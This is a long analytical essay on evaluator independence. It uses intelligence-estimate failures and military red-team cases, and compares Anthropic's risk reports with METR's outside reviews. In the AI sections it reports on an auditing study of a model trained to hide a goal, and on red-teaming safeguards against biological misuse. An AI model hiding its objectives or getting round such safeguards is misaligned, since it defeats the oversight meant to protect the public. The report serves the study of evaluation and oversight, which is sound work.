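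The CIA's analysts didn't work for Westmoreland, but they gave way because their own director wanted an estimate that everyone could sign. When an outside evaluator and a developer publish a joint conclusion, readers therefore have reason to ask whether the two agreed from the start or compromised on the wording.

### Team B

After 1961 the agencies began to underestimate Soviet deployments instead. Wohlstetter (1974), an influential nuclear strategist, argued that the United States had underestimated them for much longer than it had overestimated them. In August 1975, according to Biblio's summary of the official documents, a board of outside advisers recommended an experiment to President Ford in which a team of outside experts would write a rival estimate from the same data that the government's analysts used. The analysts became Team A and the outsiders Team B.

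Team B was asked to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimate held, according to the mandate reproduced in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025). Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the organisers had looked for experts with a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who led the panel on Soviet aims, said at its first meeting that he hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Nitze had helped write an alarming official report in 1957 that fed fears of a missile gap.

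The panel concluded that the official estimates had understated Soviet ambitions. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and Soviet specialist, later said that this was no surprise given the panel's assumptions, according to Powerbase's *Team B*. For example, Team B had no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a new way of finding submarines without listening for them, and suggested that the navy might therefore have deployed one in secret. In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the official estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had generally overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, which means that Team B had been pushing the agencies further from the truth on that subject.

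The exercise can be defended because Wohlstetter's criticism of the earlier estimates had substance, and a team told to make the strongest case for one side can find evidence that a consensus has missed. The CIA's internal draft *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* considered whether to discard Team B's report or treat it as a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction". But economists who recommend opposing advocates assume that someone argues for each side, and no third team tried to show that the Soviet threat was smaller than the official estimate. A reader who took Team B for a neutral check on Team A would have averaged a consensus with an argument for more alarm. Readers would be misled in the same way if a developer picked an outside evaluator known to think its models harmless, or a campaign group picked one known to think them deadly, and then presented the findings as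 an independent review.

### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The nuclear judgement relied partly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. The State and Energy departments thought they were for ordinary artillery, and AlterNet's *We Told You So* (2005) points out that the two departments were right. The State Department's analysts also dissented from the conclusion that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but the Energy Department did not, even though it rejected the main physical evidence. Slate quotes an explanation for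 this, that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say so.

The US government committed itself to a conclusion about Iraq's weapons before analysts had finished their intelligence estimate. Vice President Dick Cheney had already stated publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. Congress, not the White House, asked for the estimate. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, found that a draft of the public paper that supposedly summarised the estimate existed in July 2002, before Congress requested the estimate in September.

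Official inquiries agreed that the analysis was bad but disagreed about why. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the major judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. In the text OnTheIssues reproduces, it blamed "group think", a collective presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts. The committee's Republicans noted that no analyst had reported any pressure, but Democrats saw ample evidence of intimidation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. The Independent reported that Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, attributed the pressure to a "cascade of statements" about Iraq's weapons.

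In 2005, a presidential commission also found no evidence of pressure, but said that analysts had worked "in an environment that did not encourage skepticism", as the Arms Control Association reported. Media Matters (2006) points out that the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that, just after finding no politicisation, the commission's report describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves". They had questioned the reliability of Curveball, a defector who had made up his story but was an important source on biological weapons.

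These findings are compatible. Jervis observed that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had such weapons. Those analysts were under no pressure from Washington, so a shared assumption must explain much of the belief, though it explains less of the confidence with which the Americans expressed it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared the October estimate with earlier American ones and found a shift that "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers' views in 2002. That still seems about right. Pressure and shared error can also reinforce each other, because analysts who already believe the answer their boss expects have little reason to check it, and the boss has little need to pressure them.

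### Do the remedies work?

Recording dissent was already one remedy in 1960, when that year's missile estimate named the agencies that disagreed and included their figures and explanations in footnotes. This preserved the Army's argument about negative evidence, and it lets anyone compare the forecasts with the facts decades later. But readers could also choose the dissent they liked. Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers to those he got from the administration, according to a study that the Arms Control Association quotes. A dissent is also of little use to readers who never see it. In 2002 the State Department's dissent appeared in the classified estimate, but the public version didn't name the agencies that disagreed.

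The record of competing analysis is mixed. Team B had access to the government's data but reached roughly the view its members already held. The 1960 working group probably did more good by making every agency show its evidence for each suspected site, which revealed how little there was. Even so, the Air Force didn't change its mind, and the other agencies cut their forecasts sharply only after new evidence came in.

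An ombudsman can investigate only what someone reports and what the definition covers. The CIA's ombudsman investigated the Iraq estimate and found no politicisation under the narrow definition. In 2015 the Pentagon's inspector general investigated analysts' allegations that senior intelligence officers at Central Command, which ran American operations in the Middle East, had pressured them or tried to alter their work. War on the Rocks noted that the alleged pressure came from the analysts' superiors within intelligence rather than from policymakers. A definition that covers only pressure from politicians would miss this, and it would also miss pressure from an AI developer's research managers when the chief executive had applied none.

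After the Iraq estimate, Congress required intelligence agencies to set common standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, requires analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations. They must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and say why a judgement has changed since the last report. Several of these rules address faults in the Iraq estimate. According to the Senate committee, for example, analysts had not adequately explained their uncertainty to policymakers. A later version of the directive also ties words to probabilities, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. An AI developer that had to follow a similar rule couldn't use "cannot rule out" for both a 15% and a 90% chance.

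Nobody can say with much confidence that the directive has made estimates more accurate, because all the agencies adopted it, leaving no comparison group, and the truth about a secret programme often stays secret. The directive probably makes unsupported claims easier to spot, but it does much less to protect an analyst whose well-supported claim is unwelcome. In Lawfare, a former official who was in the White House and the CIA in 2025 describes public dismissals of senior officers and the loss of security clearances for dissent, all while the directive was in force. This is one critic's account, but a survey of CIA staff also found more of them worried about political influence on analysis, according to Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*. Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, writes that everyone agrees in principle that assessments shouldn't slip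 in political opinions. Agreement on that principle evidently doesn't stop people from punishing analysts.

### Where the comparison with AI evaluation holds

In-house evaluators are in a similar position to intelligence analysts. In most democracies, an intelligence service is the executive's internal tool and not an independent referee, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *How does intelligence become politicized?* A developer's evaluators also report to people whose plans depend on the answer and who may already have announced a launch date. Shared assumptions are a problem for outside evaluators too, because they often use the same benchmarks and software as in-house evaluators, read the same papers and have worked in the same few places. When the two groups agree, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than one opinion.

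The comparison fails in one way that favours AI evaluators, who can test the model itself. The Army and the Air Force could only argue about launchers until the satellites flew, but two evaluators who disagree about whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer system can test it on one.

They can do this only if the developer lets them, but the intelligence agencies were better off. The Soviet Union hid its missiles from both the CIA and the Air Force, so neither agency controlled what the other could see. When the Air Force kept its list of sites to itself, the CIA director could order it to cooperate. A developer owns the model, the test logs and the records of how its staff use the model, and it also publishes the estimate. An outside evaluator who suspects the developer is withholding something usually has nobody to appeal to. The developer also has less to lose from a mistake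 than a government that misjudges an enemy's missiles, since much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

A model's failure at a dangerous task is harder to interpret than a satellite photograph that shows no missiles. In September 1961, American analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet missiles were most likely to be, which was enough to justify a drastic cut in their estimate of how many there were. An AI evaluator who finds no dangerous capability can't work out what fraction of the possibilities the tests covered, because nobody has a complete list of the prompts, tools and plans an attacker might try.

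## How must a red team be set up to report unwelcome findings?

A red team is a group assigned to challenge a plan, system or belief from an adversary's or sceptic's point of view. A developer can ask one to look for attacks that its own tests missed.

A red team does different work from an auditor or a fixed test. An auditor checks whether an organisation followed a rule, and can truthfully pass a company that followed a bad one. A fixed test sets every model the same tasks, which makes the scores comparable but limits the test to weaknesses its designers foresaw. A red team chooses its own line of attack and switches when it finds a more promising one, which makes it better at finding weaknesses than at measuring them. If a red team breaks into a building once, that shows there is a way in, but not how often a burglar would succeed. If the team fails, the building may be secure, or the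 team may not have been very good.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the American defence secretary, uses "red team" broadly in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). The term includes stand-in enemies, devil's advocates and outsiders who offer a second judgement, so it also covers the competing teams used in intelligence. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best".

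### Six design choices

Much of the advice on red teams comes from the board's report, from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) and from a 2015 book by Micah Zenko, who drew on the experience of more than 100 practitioners. Zenko now applies these methods for a consultancy's clients, as he explains in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (2025). This advice rests on experience, and nobody has tested it by setting up similar teams in different ways and comparing the results, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors in Gujarat.

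**Who sets the scope.** In the British handbook, a sponsor inside the organisation sets the red team's question and limits. The handbook warns that an unscrupulous sponsor can use the team for "hatchet jobs" on a plan it dislikes. A sponsor can also protect a favourite plan by leaving it out of the scope. Zenko, in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, found that leaders were more willing to let a team examine their operations than their ideas, and would rather study a rival than themselves. The team should therefore be free to propose its own questions, and a sponsor who refuses one should have to do so in writing.

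**Who the team reports to.** The Defense Science Board says a red team needs "top cover", or support from someone senior enough to protect it and get its findings considered. Its best example is a US Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looks for ways an enemy could find or attack the Navy's nuclear-missile submarines. The programme answers to a senior official who can order corrections but doesn't manage the submarines. Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023) says Britain's defence ministry has a challenge office that advises the defence secretary directly.

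The submarine programme also has stable funding, so nobody can quietly cut its budget after a bad report. Careers are harder to protect. The board describes a red-team engineer who has to challenge the chief engineer, their former and future boss. Even without any threat, a team can give up its independence by trying to guess what the sponsor wants to hear.

The American missile-defence agency used red teams that differed in how much they knew about its system. Some teams had little contact with the system's builders. These teams designed countermeasures that an enemy might use, and their work had little effect on the programme. Other teams studied the system's actual weaknesses and needed a constant exchange of information with the builders, which the agency found hard to keep up.

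A red team must be free to change its method, because a real opponent adapts and a team that has to follow a script is running a fixed test. *Red Team*, King's review of Zenko's book, lists flexibility among the book's six principles, since a method that suits one problem may be useless for the next.

The UK Ministry of Defence says the sponsor must be prepared to act on the red team's findings. Its handbook says ignoring a devil's advocate can be worse than not having one, because the plan then appears to have survived a test. The US Air Force counted its red team as successful when the team's data changed a development plan or a purchase. That measure rewards a team for finding fault even when the plan is good. A better rule would require a named official to reply to each finding by a set date, and allow the official to reject it with reasons.

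### The war game that refloated its fleet

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a three-week, $250 million war game with more than 13,500 participants. American forces, called Blue, fought a fictional Gulf state, called Red. Joint Forces Command, a military headquarters, ran the game to assess a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, and the head of Joint Forces Command said publicly that Red could win.

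The command's analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, and did not include rejection. Van Riper quotes this definition in his own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024.

Van Riper avoided radio, sent orders by courier and struck first. Nineteen Blue ships, including an aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes, according to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. The controllers then ruled that only four ships had been lost and refloated the others. A fault in the simulation had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but when a retired naval officer reassessed the damage without those missiles, only one more ship survived. Van Riper's report says the controllers worked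 out how many ships Blue needed to carry on and set the losses accordingly.

From 29 July the exercise director gave orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. These included orders to switch on Red's air-defence radars and absorb the expected strikes. When Blue couldn't assemble enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. They also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander but stayed on as an adviser.

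The command's official report called the game a "major milestone" and the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful". According to War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Van Riper complained in public because the command's deputy commander had announced that the game validated the concepts.

The defenders had a reasonable case for the reset. About a fifth of the forces were training on real bases at the same time, and Zenko told Jones that those forces couldn't have continued realistically without a fleet. A senior officer at the command said the controllers had constrained Van Riper only in places, to keep the experiment and the live exercises going. Stopping a three-week event after one battle would have wasted most of the money.

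But a reset doesn't have to erase the first result. The controllers could have recorded the sinking as a finding and then refloated the ships to study something else. *Six Rules for Wargaming* says that the controllers promised to include the earlier results in the analysis but didn't. Its two writers had both worked on Pentagon red teams, one of them in this game, so they weren't neutral either. But the Defense Science Board took a similar view, calling the event more a demonstration than an experiment. Van Riper's own report says that several restrictions, such as the one-sided mock news coverage, had only a minor effect, which makes its harsher judgements easier to believe.

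The controllers' power over the result was the deeper problem. Staff responsible for the new concepts oversaw Red, Blue and the referees, and ran the analysis. According to the same two writers, independent analysts had recommended scrapping the concepts after smaller trials, and the command replaced those analysts with its own. A similar problem had appeared in a 2001 exercise, when the controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were, according to War on the Rocks. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. In 2002, Van Riper had inside knowledge, a capable staff and a public promise of free play, but he had no way to stop the people he was testing from changing the outcome.

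### Airport checkpoints before September 2001

The FAA, which regulated airport security as well as aircraft, had a red team that tried to carry weapons and mock explosives past airport checks. The team belonged to the division responsible for civil aviation security, so whenever it got through, it produced evidence that its own division had failed.

Bogdan Dzakovic, who had led parts of this work, later told the national commission on the September 11 attacks that the team had beaten security up to 90% of the time. He said officials told the team not to write up some findings or return to some of the worst airports, and began warning airports before tests. If this is right, the team could at first choose how to test, but it had no control over what happened to its results.

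Dzakovic took his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles disclosures by government employees. In February 2002 the office found a "substantial likelihood" of an abuse of authority and a danger to public safety, which justified an investigation but did not settle the complaint. The Transportation Department's inspector general then investigated and did not confirm Dzakovic's accusation that officials had deliberately covered up problems, but did find that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme.

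Whether a manager hid a report or never got round to it matters for the officials' reputations, but much less for anyone designing a red team, because the checkpoint stays the same either way. Proving suppression requires evidence of intent, while anyone who has the list of findings can see that a deadline for a written reply was missed. The 90% figure also doesn't show that a better-run team would have prevented the attacks. The hijackers relied partly on small knives, which the rules of the time allowed on board, and a red team that only checked whether screeners followed the rules would have missed that weakness.

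### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, tests each plant's guards with a mock attack at least once every three years. The attackers carry weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets, and try to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor. Before 2004 the quality of the attackers varied, because they had no common training. The industry's trade association then hired a permanent, trained attacking force from Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded about half of the plants.

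A successful attack on one of those plants would therefore embarrass the attackers' employer and might make it lose a contract. The attackers could also try less hard at Wackenhut's plants and harder at those guarded by its competitors. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, warned of this apparent conflict of interest.

A test at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, where Wackenhut also provided the guards, had already given reason to worry. In a January 2004 report, the Energy Department's inspector general considered the results unreliable because some of the guards had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand. A different department oversaw that plant, and the guards rather than the attackers had the advantage, but the case shows how easily a mock attack can be spoiled.

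The commission replied that its own staff designed the exercises and judged the results, and that no member of the attacking force could take part in a test at the plant where he normally worked. In 2005 Congress made the commission responsible for mitigating conflicts of interest in these exercises. Control by the regulator is a safeguard that Van Riper lacked. But a regulator can more easily see whether the attackers follow the plan than whether they moved a little slowly or chose not to exploit a gap in the defence.

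Tests before 2001 found serious weaknesses at nearly half of the plants, but the guards won most of the later exercises. Wackenhut's attackers may have held back, or the guards may have won because the plants had since hired more of them and built stronger defences. To separate the two explanations, the commission would have needed an independent team to attack some of the same plants, much as the colleges in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

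### Inside knowledge without inside assumptions

Insiders know where an organisation hides its weak points and which past problems nobody fixed, but they also absorb its beliefs about what is normal. Outsiders notice odd assumptions, but can waste weeks learning what every employee knows. One of Zenko's principles is that a red team should be "outside and objective, while inside and aware".

A less capable outside team can add more to an inside team's findings than a second inside team can. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws and an inside team finds 60. A second inside team also finds 60, but 55 of them are the same, so the total rises to 65. An outside team finds only 40. If its findings are independent of the first team's, about 24 will be repeats and 16 will be new, bringing the total to 76. If the outsiders share the insiders' training, tools and assumptions, the overlap grows and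 most of this benefit disappears.

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that red teams combine technical experts with good analysts who don't know the subject, and it considers six people ideal. A mixed team can still keep quiet about unwelcome findings if the experts dominate it or if everyone on it depends on the same manager.

The missile-defence agency went further and gave small groups of young officers and civilian engineers no secret information about the system. They built countermeasures from commercial parts, and some of these worked in flight tests. The groups' detachment helped them find weaknesses but didn't ensure that anyone fixed them, and the Defense Science Board couldn't tell whether their work had much impact on the programme.

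Rotating members keeps a red team from growing too comfortable with the people it tests. The British handbook favours forming a new team for each project over keeping a permanent one. The submarine programme suggests the opposite, since it had lasted about thirty years when the board praised it. A developer can combine the two approaches by keeping a permanent core, with its own budget and records, and rotating the other members. Rotation doesn't help engineers who fear returning to work under the chief engineer, and it may make that fear worse by bringing the return closer. People who expect to go back need a promise that somebody outside their old department will decide their next promotion.

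Reporting directly to the top keeps middle managers from softening a red team's findings, but it doesn't help when the person at the top is committed to the plan. In Millennium Challenge, the command's leaders wanted the concepts to succeed, so reporting to them gave Red little protection. The board notes that senior leaders are "not infrequently" the problem. A red team therefore needs a second recipient that the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a board committee or a regulator.

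### Red teams for AI models

An AI red team depends even more on access than a military one, because the developer controls the model the team attacks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams, who didn't know the goal, to investigate the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and they were looking for a hidden goal, not a dangerous capability. But the result suggests that a developer can greatly weaken a red team by limiting it to what a customer can see.

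OpenAI describes a closer arrangement with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested its protections against biological misuse in 2025. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards and models without the usual refusals, and let it switch some protections off to study others separately. The institute sent in more than a dozen detailed reports, the company fixed some of the problems, and the institute tested again. The missile-defence agency struggled to sustain this kind of exchange. This is OpenAI's own account, though, and it doesn't show which findings led to no change.

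Fixing a model and testing it again is like refloating the ships, and is just as defensible if the first result stays on the record. A developer that reports only the final round could truthfully say the red team failed, without mentioning that it succeeded twice before the repairs. The number of repairs is also informative, because a system that needed three in two weeks probably has more faults to find.

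A developer will naturally ask the red team to test for the harms named in its own safety framework, so the team should also be able to spend part of its time, perhaps a fifth, on a harm it chooses itself. It also needs a computing budget that the product team can't cut, and enough time to change its methods if it finds something unexpected.

When a red team is free to change its method, its results are hard to compare between models, so a developer can keep the fixed tests separate and use the red team to find what they miss. If the team gets a model to do something it had seemed unable to do in the fixed tests, the evaluators should add the task to the next version of the tests and reconsider their estimate of the current model's capabilities. A red team that finds nothing shouldn't lower that estimate much, especially after a short exercise with limited access.

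The authority to act on a red team's findings matters most just before a release, when a delay costs the most. The person who responds to the findings should be able to postpone the release and shouldn't earn a bonus for meeting the release date. Few executives at an AI company meet both conditions, so someone outside management may need to hold some of this authority. The red team needs its report to reach the decision-makers before they decide, in the team's own words and with the developer's reply attached. It doesn't need a veto, which could make its members cautious about reporting weak but interesting evidence.

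## How have AI developers' own assessments compared with outside reviews?

Comparing a developer's assessment with an outsider's can show whether an outsider who sees the developer's evidence draws the same conclusion, and whether the developer described that evidence fairly. It rarely shows which assessment was closer to the truth. Most published comparisons concern Anthropic. METR lists five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and no reviews of other developers' risk reports.

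### A staff survey and a "very low" risk

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May, with access to the report, non-public material from Anthropic, and some information from an earlier review.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field, though that absence is weak evidence on its own.

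METR criticised the size and wording of Anthropic's staff survey, and also found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. An invented example shows the effect of such an error. Suppose 16 employees all say that a model can't replace a junior researcher. If they are a random sample, as many as 17% of all staff might still say that it can (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If one of the 16 answers was instead left blank, the limit rises to 18%, or to 26% if that person would have said yes.

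The small sample is therefore a bigger problem than the miscount. The miscount made the result look more reassuring, and METR caught it before anyone at Anthropic did, but one clerical mistake is weak evidence of bias. A series of mistakes that all favoured the company would be much stronger evidence.

METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out a danger. AI could substantially speed up AI research long before it could do all of that research, and the speed-up could contribute to a catastrophe. This danger became the subject of the larger dispute that autumn.

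METR published its review in two versions. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and repeats the objection about acceleration before full automation. METR recommends the original to readers, and promised a further review if the actual changes affected its opinion. Publishing both versions lets readers judge how well Anthropic had done on its own. If METR had published only the updated version, they would have seen a better report and a milder review.

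Neither version covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then. Even a careful outside review of a developer's argument can be about an outdated model.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. It again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company said that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code going into its products and that AI had significantly sped up its research. It did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of that research, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported.

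The August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from something other than AI, but thought that AI had been key to sustaining it.

METR published two documents about this on 5 November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic had shown METR a private version for the review. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

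METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. It calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public report's "less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but it gave readers little idea how close the company was to 2, and they could reasonably have imagined 1.3. Checking the public report for false statements would not have caught this. METR noticed only because it could compare the two versions.

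Anthropic's conclusion was less controversial than its wording. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic may have been right, even though its public description left out the figure that cast doubt on its conclusion.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The other document of 5 November was a wider assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and records of code, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's text giving these details in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information as too sensitive, and the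 interviews excluded some topics.

METR's main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, from an index created by Epoch AI. Since October 2025, AECI scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

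METR's overall estimate of a doubling also drew on redacted evidence. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and a card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave about 1.7.

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it rests on |
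|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August risk report | Less than 2 | Leading indicators up to mid-July |
| METR, from the private August report | 1.97 | Anthropic's unpublished figures for the same period |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | The company's estimate in September |
| Anthropic, Haiku system card | About 1.7 | Scores without the newest internal models |
| METR, November, index only | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Scores including unreleased models |
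| METR, November, overall | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | All the evidence, including redacted material |

These figures don't all measure the same thing or come from the same date, so the table can't show that Anthropic's estimates were too low. But the lower published figures fall within METR's ranges, and the two sides disagreed much less about the data than November's headlines suggested.

The strongest criticism Rodriguez had seen of METR's estimate came from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that the scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's own results fit this reading, since they placed Mythos Preview almost six points above the old trend line and Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller advance released later, about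 one point above it.

The best evidence that Mythos wasn't a one-time jump comes from unreleased models. Public models alone would leave open the possibility that the pace was the same before and after Mythos, but thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper line. Outsiders can't test those models, so this evidence depends on scores that Anthropic produced and METR examined. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

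According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced by it. This is probably the most useful outside check so far, although it can't replace the hidden evidence. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

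Some of the evidence from staff is hard to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews in which employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If the 12 is accurate and progress has only doubled, most of the extra output isn't turning into better models. If it is inflated, it is another example of people badly misjudging their own speed, which METR had warned about in May. Either way, it doesn't help in deciding between 1.7 and 2.

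METR depended on Anthropic for much of this work. The two employees it worked with most closely collected data, did analysis and commented on the findings. METR considered them the two people at the company who knew most about measuring the acceleration, so excluding them would have made the assessment worse. They could still have passed the company's assumptions on to METR. However, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely to have found one because it was looking for it.

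### Does a doubled pace mean that AI doubled it?

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, an estimate that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reported. On the index figure of 1.9, the increase over the earlier pace is 0.9, and AI's share of it is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

AI's contribution alone would therefore raise the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one. The remaining 0.18 comes from other causes, such as new research methods or more staff. For AI's contribution alone to double the pace, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier one, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

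Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold then depends on which comparison the policy requires. According to Zinner, the policy compares the current pace of progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has observed without such help. Automation only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

The table shows how those phrases can lead to different calculations when starting from METR's index figure. The last row assumes, for illustration, that Anthropic's fastest extended period without AI help was 10% faster than METR's baseline.

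| Comparison | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace with the earlier average | 1.9 / 1 | 1.90 |
| Earlier pace plus AI's share, with the earlier average | 1 + (0.8 × 0.9) | 1.72 |
| Current pace with the pace expected today without AI | 1.9 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.9) | 1.61 |
| Current pace with the fastest earlier period | 1.9 / 1.1 | 1.73 |

None of these four calculations reaches 2, but the uncertainty in METR's measurement matters more than the choice of calculation. All four give more than 2 if the true speed-up is 2.8, the top of the interval, and none does if it is 1.5.

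The size of the acceleration depends on the baseline. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in Epoch AI's public index of the best models from all developers sped up by about 90% in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, emerged around the same time. A near-doubling of the pace can therefore accompany a new training method, and a baseline from before 2024 would make today's pace look even more exceptional. METR warns that it may be overestimating the acceleration if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or underestimating it if growth has sped up again recently or the index misses some of the models' effect on real work.

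Doubling researchers' output also differs from doubling the models' progress, which is what Anthropic's threshold concerns. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, he argues, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, progress may not have doubled, because researchers may still have to wait for scarce computing power to run their experiments.

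### Redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed evidence that included forecasts of future models' scores and analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR concedes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

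NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed about the evidence, although most of those who worked on the project settled on roughly a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the report alongside Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. The public version of the report doesn't show which of the redacted facts divided them.

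Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, replied the same day. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly.

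McCandlish's reasons are plausible, since a description of which training methods work best could help a rival. But protecting the public and protecting Anthropic's lead would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each concern influenced the company. Although McCandlish didn't propose it, a trusted third party could read the redacted passages, as the STREAM standard suggests for details that might help attackers, and report whether safety concerns justify every redaction.

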